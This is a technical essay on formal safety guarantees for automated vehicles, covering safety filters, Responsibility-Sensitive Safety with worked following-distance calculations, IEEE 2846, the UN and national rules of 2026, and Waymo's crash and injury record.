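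Fast replanning doesn't restore the guarantee. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) presents a method that updates its predictions 20 times a second, but acknowledges that this doesn't bound the prediction error between updates. A car that starts to swerve moves only about a centimetre off course in a twentieth of a second, but by then the automated vehicle may already be in a position where it can't avoid a collision.

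### Safety filters around a learned planner

A safety filter sits between the planner and the vehicle's controls. It lets safe commands through and changes unsafe ones or replaces them with a fallback manoeuvre. This is useful when the planner is a neural network, because a proof about the filter doesn't depend on what the network does. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachable sets and fallback plans to filter a language model's driving decisions. Its guarantee, like that of Pek and Althoff, holds only if other road users follow the assumed traffic rules.

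*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs that rely on a backup manoeuvre. Model predictive shielding accepts the planner's next command only if the backup would still work afterwards. Gatekeeper follows the planner for as long as it can before it must switch to the backup, much as Pek and Althoff's method does. The third uses a control barrier function to adjust the planner's commands gradually.

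A control barrier function h is positive when the vehicle is safe, zero at the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, gives the general definition. In the simplest version, the filter chooses the command closest to the planner's that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. The vehicle may move towards the edge of the safe set, but more slowly the closer it gets, and it can't cross. The proof requires that some available command always satisfies the condition, which may be false on ice if the engineers assumed a dry road.

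Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and is 20 metres from a stationary van. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. Let h be the distance to the van minus the stopping distance, which makes h = 10. Working out the rate of change of h gives a limit on the acceleration a at speed v:

a ≤ 5 × (αh/v − 1).

| α | What the filter permits |
|---|---|
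| 2 | Accelerating at up to 5 m/s² |
| 1 | Keeping the same speed |
| 0.5 | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 0 | Braking at the full 5 m/s², however far away the van is |

The vehicle stops short of the van with all four settings of α, so the choice affects only comfort and progress. All four require full braking when h reaches zero. If the van might also move, h has to allow for that, and the filter has to assume the same limits on other people's driving as a reachable set does.

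*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter built on barrier functions that kept an F-16 jet within safe limits in flight. The paper leaves collision avoidance with nearby aircraft, the problem that most resembles traffic, to future work.

### Computation time and lost progress

Whether these checks run fast enough depends on how much the vehicle computes. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) states that real-time verification in complex environments is still infeasible because operations on high-dimensional sets take too long. Yet Pek and Althoff's checks took under 40 milliseconds on a car's computer, and Koschi and Althoff's predictions of the next two seconds took about 10 milliseconds on average. These methods save time by using simplified models of other road users and checking one proposed path instead of computing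 everywhere the ego vehicle could go. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the simplified models can move more freely than real cars and pedestrians. The predicted sets therefore contain every real movement as well as some impossible ones, which leaves the vehicle less road to use.

A filter that is too strict can greatly reduce progress. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) tested different values of α, which sets how strict the filter is, in a simulated task with a fixed obstacle and no traffic. At the strictest setting, the filter intervened in 90.8% of steps, and only 46.8% of runs reached the goal without a collision. At the best setting, 75.6% did. At the loosest, 99.0% of runs reached the goal, but collisions were more frequent. Even at the best setting, 18% of runs had a collision, because the filter relies on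 an approximation that is accurate only for small steps. A theorem about exact motion doesn't cover that error.

Much of the loss comes from planners that ignore the filter. They repeatedly propose the same unsafe path, and the filter has to stop the car each time. Nyberg and colleagues therefore make their planner anticipate its filter, so that the car slows down early before a blind corner instead of braking hard at the last moment. They demonstrated this in a single simulated scenario.

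*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) tests the same idea more directly, in simulations where perception is sometimes wrong about whether obstacles exist. Its safety layer sends verified constraints to the planner. In CARLA, the planner responded too late or not at all, and every run ended early. In nuPlan, the planner sometimes changed lane before reaching the zone where the safety layer would brake, and the vehicle completed 29 of 39 routes. The safety layer also braked less when it received lane positions from the neural network it is meant to check, because it could then ignore supposed obstacles outside the vehicle's own lane. This makes the ride smoother, but the safety layer then depends partly on that network, so the designers have to restrict which of its outputs the layer may use.

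## Guarantees that assume reasonable behaviour from others

Pek and colleagues limit other drivers to what traffic law allows, but the law rarely gives a figure for something like how hard the car ahead may brake. Tort law, which settles who pays for harm, has a broader standard called the duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, turned this duty into formulas and called the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It rests on five rules:

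1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a collision if you can do so without causing another.

No car in traffic can be absolutely safe, so RSS guarantees only that the automated vehicle will never cause a collision, though it may still be in one. The formulas define "cause" by starting from the moment before a collision when two road users get too close. RSS prescribes what each must do from then on, and whoever fails to do it is responsible for the collision.

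### Dangerous situations and the proper response

RSS measures distance along the lane and across it. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise, but the situation isn't dangerous while there is enough space between their sides.

For the sideways distance, RSS assumes that each car might drift towards the other for the length of its response time and then correct. Suppose engineers assume that each car accelerates sideways at 0.2 metres per second squared for one second, then slows its drift at 0.8 metres per second squared. Each car moves 12.5 centimetres, so with a final margin of 10 centimetres, a gap of 35 centimetres is enough. RSS lets cars drive next to each other, unlike worst-case analysis, because its assumptions exclude much sharper movements, such as the motorway driver's swerve at 4 metres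 per second squared from 1.5 metres away.

When a situation becomes dangerous, each car must make a "proper response", which depends on whether the sideways or front-to-back distance became unsafe last. If two cars side by side drift towards each other, both must stop drifting. If one car comes too close behind another, the rear car may move freely during its response time, within a limit on acceleration, but must then brake at a stated rate or harder until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped and the distance is still unsafe, it may not set off.

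Situations that are dangerous in this sense are often far from a crash. Ruan and colleagues based ScenePilot's feasibility score on RSS but loosened its distances, because the original distances would have ruled out many near misses that a car could still physically avoid.

### The following distance

The safe gap behind another car is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

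If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, then

d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, so the rear car needs a gap of 61.5 metres. With a gap of 56.5 metres, the rear car would hit the front car 5 metres before it could stop, at about 6.3 metres per second.

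That outcome requires the rear car to accelerate for a full second while the car ahead brakes, which a working automated vehicle has no reason to do. If it held its speed for that second, it would stop 6.5 metres short of the car ahead. If it accelerated but responded in 0.8 seconds, it would still stop 1.5 metres short. When an assumption is false, the proof no longer applies, but a crash follows only if the rear car also behaves nearly as badly as the formula allows.

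The gap depends heavily on the numbers. At 20 metres per second, and with a = 2 throughout:

| Response time | Own braking (m/s²) | Assumed front braking (m/s²) | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 | 8 | 56.5 m |
| 1 s | 4 | 10 | 61.5 m |
| 1 s | 4 | unlimited | 81.5 m |
| 1 s | 6 | 8 | 36.3 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 | 8 | 34.1 m |

The last row uses example values quoted by Hasuo (2022) in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the model for logicians. Unlimited front braking means treating every car ahead as already stationary.

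### The proof

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is enough if the front car can brake harder than the rear car does (b < B). Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and if it is positive both times, the cars never touch.

The rest of the proof is by induction over time. The rear car sets off when the situation isn't dangerous, and there is no collision if it stays that way. If the situation becomes dangerous, the gap at that moment is exactly the one given by the formula, so the proper response keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car has to wait for a safe gap before it moves, so in both cases the rear car continues from a situation that isn't dangerous, and the same argument applies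 again.

The proof covers a car with many neighbours by treating each pair of vehicles separately. Each neighbour puts an upper limit on the car's acceleration. If the car must brake at 4 metres per second squared for the vehicle ahead and must only avoid speeding up for a merging vehicle, braking at 4 satisfies both limits. Sideways, each neighbour requires the car to stop drifting, and driving straight satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this pairwise method depends on the exact wording of the rules. If a car also had to speed up whenever another vehicle approached fast from behind, that rule could conflict with the need to brake for the vehicle ahead, and the software would have to consider all the vehicles together.

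In the pursuit calculation, pairwise checks failed because the boxed-in car could escape either neighbour alone but not both together. They work under RSS because, rather than having to escape, the car only has to stop adding to the danger, and RSS assumes that its neighbours will do the same.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every road user complies, no collisions occur, even on roads with blocked views. They call this "utopia". Two vehicles that can't see each other have a third between them, and if it responds properly to both, the first two can't come dangerously close unnoticed.

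When some road users break the rules, blocked views can lead to a collision in which neither party is to blame under RSS. For example, a car follows another at the proper distance on a motorway. The leader swerves at the last moment round a stationary vehicle, and the follower hits that vehicle. Under RSS, the follower could assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead. The leader broke the rules but was not in the collision. Most people would blame the driver who ran into the stationary vehicle.

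### Companies with different parameters

Hasuo describes RSS as a contract in which each party accepts the same duties and in return may rely on the others. Two companies can accept the rules and still disagree about the numerical values used in them.

Many such differences are harmless. A car's response time and its own braking affect only its own following distance, so one company's cars, which respond in 0.3 seconds, can follow at 34 metres while another company's cars keep 56.5, and each distance can be correct for the cars that keep it. But the companies' assumptions about B, the hardest braking expected of the car in front, have to be compatible with how other companies' cars actually brake. If company A assumes that nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s² and company B lets its cars brake at 10 m/s² for a child in the road, every car passes its own company's check and an A car can still run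 into the back of a B car. For following, each company's assumed B has to be at least as large as the hardest braking any other company permits its cars.

When two cars drive towards each other, each relies on more assumptions about the other, because both have to stop. RSS lets a car in its proper lane brake more gently than one on the wrong side. On a narrow street, each car's map may show the lane as its own. Suppose each plans to brake at 2 metres per second squared and expects the other to brake at 4. At 10 metres per second, with the response time and acceleration used above, each calculates that it needs 47 metres to stop and the other car needs 29, a total of 76. Because both brake at 2, they need 94. In the worst case they collide head-on, each travelling at 6 metres per second.

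Only the fifth rule still holds. It requires a driver who sees that the other car isn't braking as it should to do more than the minimum, and in this case braking a little harder would be enough. But the rule can fail when both cars use it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car plan its evasion on the assumption that the other will carry on as it is, so if both cars swerve, they may steer to the same side, as in the left-right game.

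### A road user who ignores right of way

The ego vehicle is on a main road at 10 metres per second, and a car approaches on a side road at the same speed. With the same parameters, the other car needs 29 metres to stop. The ego vehicle may drive normally while the other car is further away than this. At 29 metres, the other driver has one second left to start braking. If the car is 19 metres away and hasn't slowed, its driver has broken the rules, and at that speed the car will reach the main road in 1.9 seconds.

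The proof that no collision will occur no longer holds, but the ego vehicle still has a duty to avoid one. Suppose it is 5 metres long and the other car will cross a strip of road 2 metres wide. If the ego vehicle is less than 12 metres from the strip, it gets through first. If it responds in a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it needs just over 16 metres to stop. Between 12 and 16 metres it gets hit, unless it can swerve or speed up. If it responds in 0.3 seconds, it needs only about 9 metres to stop, so it can avoid the collision from any distance, at least on a dry road.

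Right of way also fails when two cars follow protocols that assign it differently, as arrival order and priority to the right sometimes do. RSS takes priority as an input, so it can't correct the conflict. Its fifth rule, which requires a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another, will probably make both cars brake. This prevents the crash but may leave both cars waiting, because RSS does not guarantee liveness, meaning that the cars eventually proceed.

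A driver with priority must still yield to anyone already in the way whom they can avoid. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which works through 37 types of pre-crash situation, acknowledges that the RSS formulas can therefore put all the blame on the driver with priority and none on the one who pulled out. Mobileye defends this as an error in the safe direction, since the aim is never to excuse the automated vehicle where a person would blame it. That makes sense for designing a car, but it would be a poor way to judge the person who pulled out.

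Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make similar assumptions about pedestrians. They calculate that a car must be able to stay half a metre away from someone standing on a residential street. They assume that the pedestrian might start walking, accelerate for half a second and then stop, but a person who means to block the car won't stop.

### A deliberate brake in front

The proof partly covers a driver who brakes hard to get hit from behind, since it doesn't depend on why the front car brakes. The ego vehicle stops in time if the gap is safe when the attacker starts braking and the attacker brakes no harder than the proof assumes.

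A competent attacker cuts in before braking. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second when the attacker pulls in 10 metres ahead and immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the ego vehicle responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes equally hard, it stops 4 metres behind the attacker. If it takes a full second to respond, it hits the attacker's car at a relative speed of 8 metres per second. It also hits the car if it responds in 0.3 seconds but brakes at only 4 metres per second squared. No formula could have prevented these collisions, because the gap was already too short when the attacker cut in. RSS blames the attacker but still requires the ego vehicle to try to avoid the collision.

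After an unsafe cut-in that isn't followed by braking, Mobileye expects the car behind to slow moderately until the distance is safe again. This is good practice, but opportunistic drivers exploit it because they keep the space they took, and RSS does nothing to discourage them.

### Choosing the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that a large B makes the assumptions true more often but the driving more timid, and they wanted regulators to choose the value. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends adjustable parameters as a way to fit the vehicle to local expectations about safety and usefulness. This answers the complaint that one set of numbers can't suit every country, but it doesn't help when two companies in the same city have each fitted the numbers separately.

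The most thorough criticism is *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019). Intel funded the work and Weast worked there, so it isn't a hostile review. The rear car can't determine how hard the front car can brake, because the owner may have upgraded the brakes. The rear car's own braking is also uncertain, because brakes overheat, get wet and wear out. Slopes and bends reduce braking too. The two cars may also be on different surfaces. In snow, the front car's tyres can be on a cleared track while the rear car's, slightly to one side, are on ice.

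They calculated the gap needed between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a half-second response. If both cars could brake at 1 g (9.8 metres per second squared) or better, the gap was 48.6 metres. If the rear car might manage only 0.05 g while the front car had a good surface, the gap was about 700 metres. People would not tolerate a vehicle that kept 700 metres back on a dry summer day in case of ice.

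Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Comparing where the cars stop isn't enough, because they can collide before then. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the rear car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at 4. With a one-second response time and acceleration of 2, the original formula gives a safe distance of 1.25 metres. But the gap shrinks by 3 metres during the response time and by another 4.5 before the speeds are equal, so the rear car needs 7.5 metres. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case. The original proof doesn't cover it because it assumes b < B, but if an engineer entered realistic figures for a car with excellent brakes behind an old lorry, nothing in the formula would show that the proof no longer applied.

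They deal with the weather by dividing the vehicle's operating conditions into many small sets, such as a dry, level motorway or a near-freezing bridge, and proving RSS safety within each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the vehicle has correctly identified the set it is in. It can use prior knowledge for this, for example by switching to a slower mode when a ball rolls into the road, since a child may follow. This doesn't remove the uncertainty, as they concede, but it lets engineers estimate it.

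### Excess caution

At 20 metres per second, a gap of 56.5 metres is longer than the 40 metres of the two-second rule. With 5-metre cars, it allows about 1,170 cars an hour in a lane instead of 1,600. At 30 metres per second, the same parameters require 103 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves reject a rule that would require 45 metres at that speed, because motorway drivers commonly keep much less. So either the parameters have to be much less cautious than in the worked example, or cars that use RSS will leave gaps that other drivers fill.

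Replies to this mostly change the assumed braking. *Vision Zero* (2019) generalises the RSS distance to any pair of braking patterns, so engineers don't have to assume one constant rate for each car. Another option is to adapt the parameters while driving. *VLM-CASE* (2026) summarises calibration studies in which parameters fitted to average human driving were sometimes too lax for bad conditions and too strict for good ones.

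*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares RSS with three models that define danger differently. One is based on UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated lane keeping, and uses the time until two cars would collide if neither changed speed or direction. RSS is more cautious when two cars travel 5 metres apart at the same speed. They would never collide by the other model's measure, but RSS would require the rear car to brake.

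### Errors in sensing

The proof assumes that the software has the correct positions and speeds. If the software misses a car, the vehicle won't respond to it, and if it detects a car that isn't there, the vehicle may brake hard in front of real traffic.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using three sensing systems built on different technologies. Each classifies the situation as dangerous or safe, and the majority result is used. If each system misses a danger with probability at most p per hour, raises a false alarm with probability at most p per hour, and any two err together at most c times as often as independent systems would, the majority is wrong with probability at most 6cp² per hour. With p = 1/100,000 and c = 1, this bound is 6 in 10 billion, which meets their target of one in a billion. Testing each system separately would then take on the order of 100,000 hours instead of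 a billion.

The weak point is c. If it were 10, the bound would be 6 in a billion and miss the target. Two systems would then fail together about once in a billion hours, too rarely for 100,000 hours of testing to reveal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that c should be small because sensors fail in different ways. In fog, for example, a camera tends to miss objects while a lidar reports ones that don't exist. This is plausible, but it means the bound depends on an engineering judgement. Koopman and colleagues add that any sequence of bad readings has a nonzero probability, so a proof about real sensors can't be absolute.

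### Machine-checked and extended versions

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the RSS argument about braking in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with physical motion. Their theorems cover one car following another and two cars approaching head-on in one lane. They also proved that the distances are minimal, meaning that with any smaller gap some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. Anyone who finds RSS too cautious therefore has to dispute its assumptions rather than its formula.

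The verified rules were also translated into Python in a way that preserves the proof, provided that the computer's arithmetic is exact. In a simulation, a monitor derived from the model raised an alarm when a deliberately faulty rear car accelerated for one step too long. The faulty car then hit the one in front, but the proper response at the moment of the alarm would have prevented the collision. Sideways movement remains unproved because the method relies on a car having to stop before it reverses, whereas a car can drift left and then right without pausing.

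Other researchers have extended the RSS rules. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents an algorithm that works out the conditions a safety proof needs at a junction. Goal-aware RSS adds a destination. A car that must pull over on the hard shoulder could obey the original rules and never get there, so goal-aware RSS works backwards from the goal to find what must be true before each manoeuvre for the rest to succeed. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses the pull-over case as its example. Goal-aware RSS guarantees arrival only under its assumptions about the other cars, but it starts to address progress, which the original rules leave out.

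RSS also works as a safety filter. In the design described in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), an ordinary planner drives until the RSS condition fails, a simple controller then carries out the proper response, and the planner takes over again once there is a comfortable margin. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) puts a similar guard around a neural network that drives from sensor data, and converts the RSS stopping distance into a limit on throttle and brake. The guard checks for obstacles only on the network's planned path, because a fixed zone ahead of the car caused needless braking for parked cars and for oncoming traffic on bends. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside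 the vehicle, where network delay adds to the response time. In its worked example, an extra 0.2 seconds lengthens the gap by nearly 7 metres.

### IEEE 2846

If a guarantee is only as good as its assumptions, developers need some agreement about what to assume. The main attempt to establish one is IEEE 2846, published in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It includes ways to check whether a safety model makes the minimum assumptions, but it isn't a version of RSS and doesn't require RSS.

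The standard specifies which quantities developers must bound, but it doesn't set common values for them. Companies A and B above could both follow it, one using 8 metres per second squared and the other 10. IEEE (2025) published a companion document, IEEE 3321, in April. According to the IEEE working group, it helps developers decide which assumptions apply in a given scene, when to update them as the scene changes, and how to choose and justify their values.

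The standard is still in force. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds scenarios and kinds of road user. According to a status report from IEEE (2026), the approved draft was on sale in May 2026 and the formal version was due that summer. The working group had eight voting members: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Neither Mobileye nor Tesla was among them, although a shared braking figure would be most useful if every company whose cars follow one another agreed to it. The group planned to take proposals for its next projects at a July workshop in San Diego.

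## Legal duties and the record of deployed fleets

IEEE 2846 is a voluntary standard. The laws that bind companies mostly compare an automated vehicle with a good human driver. They contain few numbers and rarely address how such a driver would respond to someone who deliberately misbehaves.

### UN Regulation 157 and its model drivers

UN Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. It covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. A person on board must take over when the system signals.

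Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It must also avoid a collision when it can do so safely without causing another, a duty close to the fifth rule of RSS. An annex offers two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which crashes are preventable. They cover three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle, or the car ahead brakes. A crash counts as preventable if the model driver would have avoided it.

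In the first model that *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes, the simulated driver does not react to a neighbouring car until that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. It brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds, and takes another 0.6 seconds to reach its full deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared.

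Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second when a car travelling at 15 starts to pull in ahead. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres during the model driver's reaction time and by about 9.5 more before the speeds match, so the model driver avoids a crash only if the gap was at least 21 metres. An automated vehicle that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes in the same way needs about 12.5 metres. If someone cuts in 15 metres ahead, by accident or to stage a crash, the collision counts as unpreventable under the model even though that automated vehicle could have prevented it. The vehicle would still be under the general duty to avoid any collision it safely can.

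Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 near-crashes from an American project that recorded the driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers replaced the volunteer's braking with the model's. The first model generally braked later than the volunteers had and crashed in three cases. The second, which brakes gently for a developing risk and harder for an imminent one, started braking substantially earlier than the volunteers had, possibly because it overreacts to small sideways movements.

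The volunteers have a perfect record because the sample contained only near-crashes and left out distracted drivers. They are still a fair comparison for a model meant to represent a careful driver. A regulator who relied on the first model would excuse some crashes that attentive people avoid. The second model would favour a car that gives up its space whenever a neighbouring car drifts, and impatient drivers would soon learn to take that space.

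### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they come in two versions. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. The global technical regulation is a template that the United States, China and Canada can each decide whether to use.

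The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, probably as Regulation 185.

Both versions require the vehicle to obey traffic law and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The rules set no numerical limits on performance, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft template. The manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and an authority or an assessor reviews it. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report safety problems.

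The draft also states that the vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objects that the ban does not account for other people's unpredictable behaviour. This objection seems weak, since a car that someone else hits has not usually caused the collision. Deciding what counts as a cause is much harder when both vehicles contributed.

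SAE's *Clarification on crash causation* (2026) proposes that manufacturers look for the root cause of any collision during their own road tests and show how they have dealt with their system's part in it. Suppose cars from companies A and B collide in testing because A's cars go in order of arrival and B's give priority to traffic from the right. If each company dealt with its part by adopting the other's rule, the cars would still be incompatible.

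The alliance's other main complaint is that there is no agreed way to measure a "competent and careful" driver. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves this to manufacturers, who should explain how they apply the idea and allow for national differences, and it does not presume that any one approach is better. Two companies could therefore get approval with different views of how a careful driver handles a tie. The working group planned to discuss the comparison with a competent and careful driver, as well as interactions with other road users, at a meeting in The Hague from December 7 to 11, according to its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs.

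### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same comparison. Ministers must write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company behind an authorised vehicle is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the software's driving. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to have the whole system operating in the second half of 2027.

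As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general federal standards, whereas European authorities approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. American law also requires those standards to be objective, and a braking distance meets that requirement more easily than a comparison with a careful driver. According to Sidley, the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules.

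The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, plans to update guidance from 2017, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. It is also working on a rule for vehicles without manual controls. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and aims to replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework.

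States regulate automated vehicles differently. Texas bars its cities from regulating them. Maxwell reports that California adopted rules that let police issue citations to the companies operating them. In Arizona, a bill to make companies report near misses to regulators failed. Such reports would have been useful for studying how people treat automated vehicles, because most people who cut in front of one or step into its path never cause a crash.

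### Whether the law requires tests with hostile or unfamiliar traffic

None of these laws appears to require a test with another company's automated vehicle or with a road user who is trying to make the vehicle fail. Regulation 157's three situations cover the cutting in and braking that a fraudster uses to stage a crash, but not an opponent who adapts to the automated vehicle. The British Act leaves detailed requirements to later rules. Neither law firm's account of the UN rules mentions a test of either kind. An annex to the UN rules lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). But the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests.

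Authorities could still ask for these tests under the UN rules. The authorities audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and may demand further testing. After the standoffs in Austin and the cones in Denver, a company could hardly call either kind of trouble unforeseeable. Hiring someone to put out cones would be easy, but testing with a competitor's car requires the competitor's cooperation, and the published accounts mention no duty to provide it.

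### Waymo's crash record

Among automated fleets, Waymo's has the most detailed public crash record. Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of March 2026, with human driving in the same five areas over the same period. Its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer with any reported injury and 82% fewer that set off an airbag.

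According to Waymo's data hub, the 94% corresponds to 47 fewer crashes, so human drivers would have had about 50 over the same distance, and Waymo had three. The table gives this result and three others from an earlier release of the Waymo data. The counts follow from the published percentages and differences. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from those counts, treating crashes as independent random events and the human figure as exact.

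| Crashes with | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious or fatal injury | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| An injured pedestrian | 94 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 44 | 8 | 82% | 64% to 92% |

Chance can't explain reductions this large. A biased comparison could explain part of them, and Waymo's own researchers made the comparison. They also wrote an earlier paper covering 56.7 million miles, which *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted after peer review. Companies have to report crashes to NHTSA, so Waymo could not easily hide a serious one. The human crash rate involves more judgement. Nobody randomly assigned the same trips to people and software, so researchers have to estimate how often people would have crashed on those streets at those times.

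Insurance data provides a partial check. A study by the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with those for human drivers, and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The comparison didn't depend on Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate, although Waymo staff again helped to write the study.

The results also apply only to particular places. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped. The comparison covers five areas, while The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) puts the company's expansion at 15 American cities and counting, each with its own streets and driving customs.

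### Crashes that other road users begin

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its headline figures don't show what share another road user started, though they allow a rough inference. Usually one car starts a two-car crash, so about half of the cars in such crashes are there because of someone else's mistake. A vehicle that never started a crash, but was no better than people at avoiding those that others start, would therefore be in about half as many two-car crashes as a human-driven car.

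Waymo's reductions are much larger than half, so its cars probably also avoid most of the crashes that others would have started. Crashes that involve nobody else weaken this inference, since a car that never starts a crash avoids all of those. But they would have to make up 64% of human drivers' injury crashes to explain an 82% reduction, which is implausible on city streets. The inference also assumes that people drive around Waymos roughly as they do around other cars.

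The earlier paper found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to Waymo. Drivers there often disagree about who goes first, so this is good evidence that Waymo's cars cope with people who don't yield when they should. The crash figure doesn't measure how long the cars wait, or whether drivers have learned to push in ahead of them.

The record also provides little evidence about crashes between automated vehicles. If one car in 50 on these streets were automated, and a Waymo were as likely to hit one of them as any other car, the expected number of Waymo's three serious crashes involving another automated vehicle would be only 0.06. Even if encounters between automated vehicles were ten times as dangerous as those with other cars, the expected number would be well below one. Almost all of the 220 million miles therefore test how Waymo's cars mix with human drivers, and a street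 full of different companies' robotaxis remains nearly untested.

The same limit applies to rare attacks. If a particular kind of deliberate attack had never happened in 220 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one per 74 million miles or so, at 95% confidence. At Waymo's 4 million miles a week, that would be nearly three attacks a year. Attacks also don't occur at a steady rate, because people can copy a method from a video.

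### Injuries from sudden braking

A passenger can be hurt without a collision. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025. The figure comes from American workplace-safety records that the news site TechCrunch obtained. Zoox test drivers said that in July 2026 the company's modified Toyota SUVs were still braking too hard, at almost any speed, when the software wrongly detected something on the road.

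One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. Most people would accept that risk to protect children, but braking for an obstacle that doesn't exist carries the same risk and protects no one. It also endangers the car behind. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, one second apart, the driver behind will hit the car in front if they take 1.5 seconds to react, even if they then brake just as hard. In a count of who began each crash, this one would probably be attributed to the driver behind for following too closely, although it would not have happened without the false alarm.

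Waymo's record of 220 million miles excludes these injuries because it covers only trips without a human driver. Richman gives no test mileage, so we can't calculate a rate from the 24 injuries.

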